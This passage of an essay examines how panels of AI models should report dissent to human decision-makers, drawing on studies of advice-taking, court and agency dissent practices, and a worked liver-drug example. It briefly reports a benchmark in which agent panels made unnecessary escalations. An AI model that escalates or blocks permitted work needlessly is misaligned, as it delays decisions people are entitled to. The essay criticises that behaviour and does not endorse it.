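| Followed correct advice: separate verdicts hidden | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Followed correct advice: separate verdicts visible | 80.0% | 69.4% |
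| Rejected wrong advice: separate verdicts hidden | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice: separate verdicts visible | 25.0% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two verdicts agree made people more willing to follow the advice, right or wrong. Seeing them conflict made no measurable difference.

This experiment doesn't show that people can't use disagreement. Conflict between the verdicts was no more informative than agreement, so participants were right to ignore it. They also received no feedback that could have taught them what the conflict meant, and they saw two partial assessments from one model rather than assessments from separate advisers.

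The studies also differed in what people had to do with the disagreement. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants saw several verdicts and had to combine them. The car buyers received a combined verdict and may have assumed that the system had already resolved the conflict. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a note that two models disagreed is unlikely to change many decisions when it follows a synthesizer's confident answer.

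Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. Hiding verdicts that agree would keep the agreement from falsely reassuring users. But this would work only if users didn't also take the absence of a warning as reassurance, and they probably would after using the system for a while. To explain what a conflict means, developers must measure how often their system is wrong when its parts disagree.

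By contrast, participants who read a short explanation followed correct advice more often and were about as likely as others to reject wrong advice. Their decisions improved a little, mainly because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. Across the whole experiment, participants who overrode the advice replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more than twice as often as they corrected a mistake.

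### A second model that objects

An earlier experiment tested something closer to a dissenting opinion. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI model made a prediction for each review and was wrong on 8 of the 20. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw the words in the review that supported it. A third group saw all of this, plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.

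People who saw the dissent agreed with the first model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the words supporting its prediction. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but with about 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss. If accuracy really stayed level while people followed fewer wrong predictions, they must also have rejected more correct ones. The people who saw the dissent also reported less trust in the AI's predictions than any other group.

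A fourth group helps explain why the dissent worked. These participants saw evidence on both sides, but only from the first model, which highlighted the words that counted for and against its own prediction. They followed the model's mistakes more often than the people who saw a second model disagree, so a separate objector was more effective than counter-arguments from the same source. This is some reason to report a dissent as a particular model's view instead of adding its points to the majority's answer as qualifications.

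The dissent in this study consisted only of a verdict and some coloured words. Every review came with a dissent, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the results don't show how people would react to a dissent that appeared only occasionally.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 944 people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw an AI model's recommendation and sometimes a second opinion, and the researchers varied how often the second opinion disagreed with the AI. Always showing the second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Both effects were stronger when the second opinion disagreed more often. It made little difference whether participants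 thought the second opinion came from another person or another AI model.

Lu and colleagues trace the problem to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and a second 70%, and they err independently on yes-or-no questions. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the first adviser will be right in 79% of those disagreements, so a user who becomes more sceptical of the first adviser whenever the second disagrees will usually be doubting a correct answer.

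In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion instead of always receiving one. Those who asked at least once were less likely to accept the AI's mistakes than similar people who had no second opinions, and no more likely to reject its correct answers. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The comparison is weaker than the others because participants chose whether to ask. Letting people ask is still sensible, since they may sense which recommendations look doubtful. But someone who is confidently wrong won't ask, and an engineer who has never heard about the flood has no reason to open the dissent that mentions it.

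### How people treat a dissenting human adviser

Psychologists studied lone dissenters among human advisers long before anyone studied them on AI panels. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004), in *Combining advice*, found that people who receive a few opinions tend to discount an extreme one. In their main study, feedback on the accuracy of the outlying opinions strengthened this tendency more easily than it weakened it. *The benefit of additional opinions* (2004) describes the same tendency, along with people's habit of giving their own opinion more weight than anyone else's.

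Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, with a bonus for accuracy. They then showed each student two, four or eight other students' estimates and let them revise their own. The students mostly ignored the estimates furthest from their own. They still gained a good deal from the advice, but they would have gained more by ignoring the estimates furthest from the group's consensus instead.

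This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that dissents will correct a decision-maker's mistakes. Readers who already doubt the majority will probably welcome a dissent, but those who agree with the majority would benefit most if the dissent were right, and they are likely to ignore it because it is far from what they already think.

It also shows that discounting a lone dissenter can be reasonable. If eight people estimate the date of a battle and one is a century away from the rest, that person is probably wrong. The reader has only the estimates to go on. But a model that answers no and attaches the flood report gives the engineer a reason that doesn't depend on how many other models agree. The formula for a majority's lead assumes that every vote is equally informative, so it doesn't apply when one adviser can show evidence that the others lacked.

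### What researchers have not tested

None of these experiments tested a full written dissent from an AI system. Participants saw votes, highlighted words or a few sentences of explanation, rather than a text that set out the majority's argument, explained where it went wrong and pointed to evidence they could check. Ginsburg's dissent in *Ledbetter* did all three, and the State Department's objection on Iraq's aluminium tubes did so at least in part. Written dissents might help readers tell good advice from bad, or they might just be more persuasive, as agreement was for the car buyers.

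The participants were mostly crowd workers or students, and Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. Professionals should be better at recognising a sound objection. But they also have stronger opinions, and if they discount advice that is far from those opinions, as the students did, they may be harder to persuade. It is unclear which effect would be larger for a doctor or a bridge engineer.

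The decisions also had low stakes, since someone who misjudges a stranger's income loses at most a small bonus. Someone responsible for a patient or a bridge would presumably read more carefully. But they might also use a dissent as an excuse for delay, or ignore it because the decision is already made, as the administration largely did with the estimate on Iraq. The tasks were also short, and nobody has followed users for months to see whether they keep reading dissents that usually turn out to be wrong.

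Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays. The first shows every adviser's verdict. The second adds the majority's lead and an estimate of confidence. The third shows a single reconciled answer with a confidence estimate and access to the full panel. Each would include an explanation of how much disagreement is normal. Their paper contains no human experiment, and its assumption that people rely less on a correct majority as they see more splits is still untested.

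A good test of minority reports would add a fourth display that shows the dissenting models' full reasons. Working engineers could assess past cases with known outcomes, including some where the minority was right and some where it was wrong. The researchers would assign the displays at random so that harder cases weren't shown with more dissents. They would then count how often a dissent led engineers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

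## What the cases share and what an AI minority report should contain

Someone has to decide what a full minority report should contain before anyone can test whether it helps a decision-maker. The five human institutions offer some guidance, because each made different choices.

| | US Supreme Court | Court of Justice of the EU | IPCC | FDA advisory committees | US intelligence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
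| Who may dissent? | Any justice | Nobody | Any government, on the summary; authors record rival views in the chapters | Any voting member | Any agency, but no individual analyst |
| Are names attached? | Yes | No dissents | Governments usually, scientists no | Yes | Yes, in the classified text |
| Are reasons required? | No, but justices nearly always give them | No dissents | Yes on paper, though Austria gave none | Members explain their votes aloud, briefly | Agencies give them, in anything from a sentence to two paragraphs |
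| Where does the dissent appear? | With the ruling | Nowhere | In a footnote, or as a range in the joint text | In the vote count and transcript | In the text, a note or an annex |
| Must the decision-maker answer it? | No, though the majority often does | No dissents | No | No, but the FDA must document its own reasons | No |
| Main cost | Time, and unclear law when no reasoning has a majority | Cryptic rulings and no warning of change | Slow meetings and vague wording | A count that hides conditions and depends on the question | Summaries can drop the dissent |

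The best-measured pattern is that a final vote understates how much the members disagreed. Counts of justices who switched sides before publication suggest this, as does the drop in unanimous FDA votes after members began voting simultaneously.

Dissents also seem more useful for flagging a case for review than as authority for later decisions. Later Supreme Court opinions seldom cited them, but the Court was much more likely to hear an appeal when a lower-court judge had dissented, partly because such cases are harder.

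Two other lessons rest on individual episodes. One is that the reasons for a disagreement help more than a count of who disagreed, as they did when the FDA wrote the limits on molnupiravir and when Congress changed the law on unequal pay. The other is that a warning belongs beside the claim it qualifies. The 2007 sea-level range and the doubt about African uranium, which was put in the wrong place, both suggest this. These lessons are plausible and easy to apply. But people remember such episodes because of how they turned out, and nobody has counted the well-placed, well-argued warnings that readers ignored.

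### How AI dissenters differ from human ones

Judges who need a government to reappoint them have a reason to keep their votes secret, as the judicial trilemma describes. A language model doesn't need reappointment, so naming it does no comparable harm. Readers can also learn from the name which company made the model and whether the models on one side have a common origin. With the name, the report should give the version and any role the developer assigned, because the same model may object in one role and agree in another.

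Naming the model that dissents can't show conviction, though, because the model gives up nothing by dissenting. A justice who dissents gives up time and perhaps some goodwill, which suggests that the point matters to that justice.

A developer can clear an AI panel's memory and have it decide the same case again within minutes, which is impossible with a court's justices. Repeating the vote is worthwhile because a single vote depends partly on chance. Suppose each of seven models answers yes to a question in 80% of its runs, and the runs are independent. With the same models and evidence, the panel will vote 7 to 0 for yes about 21% of the time, 6 to 1 about 37% and 5 to 2 about 28%. An objection that a model raises in nine runs out of ten therefore deserves more attention than one it raises in only one, unless the rare objection includes evidence that the reader can check.

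A minority report should count each model once, even if it was run ten times, and state separately how consistent its answers were. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's usual answer is right. Repeating a question shows how stable the model's answer is, but not whether it is correct.

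Human dissents are scarce because they take effort, and their scarcity makes them informative. Software removes that effort, and Prakash's system produced a minority report in almost every session. Courts can rely on judges to limit their own dissents, but an AI panel needs a limit set by someone other than the dissenters.

Giving minorities too much weight also causes problems. In *DiscernBench* (2026), agents working under institutional rules had to choose whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate. Panels of specialised agents often made more unnecessary escalations than a single agent did. A minority's recommendation, usually to escalate, could sway the final decision, depending on the model and the role. A health agency that received minority warnings about every drug would either delay useful treatments or learn to ignore the warnings.

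Shared errors do the most damage to vote counts. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models producing trading signals agreed even though they never communicated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. People share errors too, but less. On the study's three sets of items, human annotators amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, and the models to 2.2 to 2.5. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

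Models often make the same mistakes, so disagreement between unrelated models deserves more weight than the vote count suggests. The report can combine objections that two models make for the same reason, but it should keep objections separate if they rest on different evidence.

### The format, field by field

Developers have few examples to copy. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles language models play in human decisions, lists eleven papers in which a model helps a group reach consensus but only two in which it generates or supports minority opinions.

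NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* is a better template. Under it, a memo defines the issue, lists the facts both sides accept, and sets out each position with its reasons, consequences and recommendations. A representative of each view approves the memo before it goes to the next level of management. An AI version could have six fields.

The first field records how the panel split and how the developer composed it. The American vaccine committee's 5 to 1 vote in June 2025 meant little to anyone who didn't know that the health secretary had just replaced all the committee's members. For an AI panel, this field lists each model's name, version and role, and how consistently it gave its answer. It also lists the models that the developer tried and left out, while FDA transcripts don't include the equivalent information about human experts.

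The next field should give the premise on which the sides disagree. In the contract case, the 2 to 1 vote did not show that the two judges in the majority rejected each other's grounds. In 2002 the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but rejected the best-known evidence. If the report lists the shared premises first, as NASA's memo does, the reader can concentrate on the one in dispute. The field should also identify whether the dispute is about facts, values or the meaning of the question.

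The third field gives the evidence for each side. Tuvalu's footnote in the IPCC's 2007 summary is a good example because it cited a page that readers could check. Dissenting models should cite their sources and write their own part, and a synthesizer should not change the wording of a dissent. US drug law offers a precedent for this protection. According to the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, a scientific review counts as the reviewer's own work, and managers may not change it once it is final.

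The fourth records each model's first answer, before any discussion, and any facts that only that model had. The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting is the closest human example. Ersoz recommends checking whether a panel's final votes match its first ones, and treats a match as a sign that the deliberation was only for show. That inference is too strong, because a model that was right at the start has no reason to change its answer. Changed answers are more informative, because a switch after reading a new document probably reflects new information, while a switch after seeing that four other models disagree may only be conformity.

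The fifth field covers what would change the result. The IPCC's 2021 report named the ice-cliff process behind some of its highest sea-level figures, which let other researchers test it. Prakash's system lists conditions for reopening a decision. An AI panel can do both by stating which finding would change each side's position, so the decision-maker knows what to investigate.

In the last field, the AI states what the decision-maker should do differently if the minority is right. Ginsburg's dissent on unequal pay, for example, gave Congress a rule to adopt. If the decision-maker would do nothing differently, the reader can stop there.

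### Seven models and a liver drug

Suppose a health agency asks seven models whether to approve a drug for a rare liver disease. In a one-year trial of 412 patients, the drug lowered a blood marker of liver damage by 38% compared with a placebo. The trial was too short to show whether fewer patients needed transplants. Five models answer yes and two answer no. A synthesizer with a prompt that asks for "a single, coherent conclusion", like one reprinted in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, might write this:

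> The agency should approve the drug. It lowered a key marker of liver damage by 38% compared with placebo and caused few serious side effects. Patients with lower levels of this marker need fewer transplants. As with any new treatment, the agency should continue to monitor long-term outcomes.

The last sentence is all that remains of the dissent, and it would fit any drug. The same panel's output in the six-field format might look like this:

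| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Split and panel | Approve now, 5 to 2. In favour: A, B and C (first developer), D and E (second developer). Against: F (third developer) and G (fourth developer). None had an assigned role. In ten repeats of the discussion, A, B and C ended at yes every time, D eight times and E six times. F ended at no every time and G nine times. The developer of the panel tried nine models and left out two because of their price. On past drug decisions, the seven models' errors had an average correlation of 0.4. |
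| Where the sides part | All seven accept that the drug lowers the marker and has mild side effects. They disagree about whether lowering the marker prevents transplants, which is a question of fact. |
| Evidence | In favour: in six studies, patients with lower marker levels needed fewer transplants. Against: an older drug also lowered the marker, but after four years its patients had needed as many transplants as those on placebo (F, citing a trial registry). The six studies did not test a treatment, so patients with low levels may just have been healthier (G). |
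| First answers | 4 to 3 in favour. E first answered no and switched after reading the other answers, without citing new evidence. At the start, only F had the registry results. |
| What would change the result | F and G would accept a trial in which lowering the marker led to fewer transplants. D would switch if the older drug worked in the same way as the new one. Without the registry results, F ended at yes in eight of ten repeats, while G still ended at no in nine. |
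| If the minority is right | Do not approve the drug on the marker alone. Either wait about three years for transplant results, or approve it on condition that a transplant trial is already enrolling patients, and tell patients that the benefit is unproven. |

The 5 to 2 vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five yes votes come from two developers and the two no votes come from two others. If the votes were independent and each model were right 70% of the time, the majority would be right with a probability of about 93%. With a correlation of 0.4, the seven votes provide only about as much evidence as two independent votes. E's yes vote is also unreliable, since E switched without new evidence and changes its answer from one repeat to the next.

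F and G may still be wrong. The older drug may have lowered the marker in a way that does nothing for the liver, and an official could reasonably side with the majority. But the official now knows to ask a liver specialist whether the older drug's failure is evidence about the new one. A middle course is conditional approval with a transplant trial under way, which costs some money if the majority is right and limits the harm if it is wrong. In the aducanumab case, the FDA never let its committee vote on the equivalent question.

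A program can fill in the votes, first answers and repeats from its logs, which leaves less for a synthesizer to get wrong. The developer could copy NASA's rule and have a model from each side approve the description of the dispute. Models may approve these descriptions too readily, so people should check some of the descriptions against the logs.

### When to leave the minority report out

The dissent over the liver drug deserves a minority report because it could change what the agency does. Many disagreements don't meet that test. If the models disagree about a sum or the date of a law, the system should check the answer instead of reporting the dispute. It can also leave out an objection that cites no evidence and disappears when the panel runs again, or one that a model raises only when its role requires it to object.

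NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* similarly excludes objections that begin "I would prefer…". The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes a proper dissent as the view that a decision "needs to be changed for the good of NASA".

Vote counts alone are a poor threshold for issuing a minority report. At the rates found in *Minority Sentinel*, a system that wrote a report for every 2 to 1 split would write about 39 per 100 questions, and the minority would be right in ten of them. At ten minutes per report, users would spend about 40 minutes reading for each correct minority. That is reasonable for a decision about a bridge or a drug, provided the reader can tell which ten are right. For routine questions it is too much, and people would soon stop opening the reports.

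A unanimous panel produces no minority report, but its output should still include the first field, so the reader can see how closely the models are related.

Anyone who might set the threshold for reporting dissent has a weakness. If the majority sets it, as the IPCC's lead authors in effect do, it can filter out its critics. NASA and the Supreme Court let dissenters decide whether a disagreement is significant enough to report, which works because people give something up when they dissent. Without that restraint, AI agents might report every quibble. A developer knows how often the system makes mistakes but may prefer answers that leave out disagreement because they sell better. An official knows the stakes but could raise the threshold after seeing an awkward objection.

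The official's organisation should probably set the threshold in advance for each type of decision, using error rates the developer has measured. The health agency might ask for a minority report whenever a model cites checkable evidence that would change the approval or its conditions. The system would keep the other objections in its logs, and someone outside the team would read a random sample to check whether the threshold was excluding anything important.

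NASA also separates everyday disagreement from dissent that managers must review. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) treats well-reasoned informal dissent as part of a healthy organisation, while a Formal Dissent can go up to the agency's head.

### Rules that make officials answer

A minority report can meet any threshold and still go unread. Some laws are meant to prevent this by requiring officials to explain why they rejected advice.

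A committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses new drugs, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise them. *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) requires the committee to seek a scientific consensus. If it can't reach one, its opinion must contain the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The EU's highest court, by contrast, has never published dissenting opinions. When the Commission departs from the committee's opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation, and the amended text on EU Monitor keeps that duty. But the Commission doesn't have to answer the minority when it follows the majority.

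American drug law requires less. Within 90 days of receiving a committee's advice, the FDA must announce a decision or explain why it hasn't made one, and it must document its reasons. When it approves a new drug, it must also publish a summary of any disagreements among its own reviewers and how it resolved them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closer to answering dissenters directly. An employee who helps write or review a document can formally refuse to concur with it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*, the agency responds in writing to the form the employee files.

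A court can give such a duty some force. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain important departures from its scientific advisers' recommendations. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, sent back the agency's ozone standard for protecting plants and other aspects of public welfare. The agency had relied on a three-year average without properly answering its advisers' concern that this could hide unusually damaging years. In 2020 the agency gave a fuller explanation but kept the standard, which was not the one its advisers wanted.

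These rules illustrate a duty to respond, but they don't show whether it improves decisions. Responses to recommendations from coroners, who investigate unexpected deaths, provide some evidence. Since November 2009, most organisations that receive a coroner's recommendation in the Australian state of Victoria have had to reply in writing within three months, and the court publishes the replies. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed recipients about 164 recommendations. The organisations had carried out 37% in response to the coroner, had already taken the recommended action in 36%, and had rejected 27%.

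A study from before the duty took effect found that Victorian organisations had accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part. The similar figures give no sign that the duty had a large effect, but they don't prove it had none, because the two studies used different methods. It may have had a small one, since for 52% of the recommendations they carried out, organisations said that having to reply publicly was an important reason.

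England and Wales show how a duty to respond can fail. Recipients of a coroner's report have 56 days to reply, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of reports on suicide and mental health. Response rates were as low as 58% in some studies, nobody enforced the duty, and coroners raised the same concerns year after year.

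Response rates were lower for other subjects. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found published replies from fewer than half of recipients, though some replies may not have been published. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, the rate was 51% for health service bodies and 29% for government. The Chief Coroner now names organisations that miss the deadline, most recently in *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026).

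A reply may also avoid the question. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises an analysis of 210 replies about mental health deaths. The analysis found generic answers, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, and attempts to blame other organisations.

Better evidence comes from efforts to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. In a trial in American clinics, software showed doctors the relevant guideline when they prescribed an antibiotic and prompted them to write a justification. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, this reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group. A smaller pilot had found no significant effect. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports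 that inappropriate prescribing rose after the trial ended. A year later, only doctors who had seen how their prescribing compared with that of top performers were still doing better than the controls.

Unlike a coroner's letter, the prompt reached the doctor before the decision and concerned a single prescription. Victorian coroners issued their recommendations an average of almost three years after the death. An AI minority report can also arrive before the decision, and the agency's software could withhold approval until the official answers the dissent in a sentence or two.

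However, the antibiotic prompt was meant to make doctors follow a guideline that experts had already agreed on. A minority report is more likely to be wrong than right, so a rule that pressured officials to accept it would do harm. The official should have to give a reason but be free to reject the dissent. For the liver drug, the official might write, "Our specialists say the older drug acts differently, and the transplant trial is already enrolling." If a language model writes that sentence instead, the official can approve the drug without reading what F and G found.
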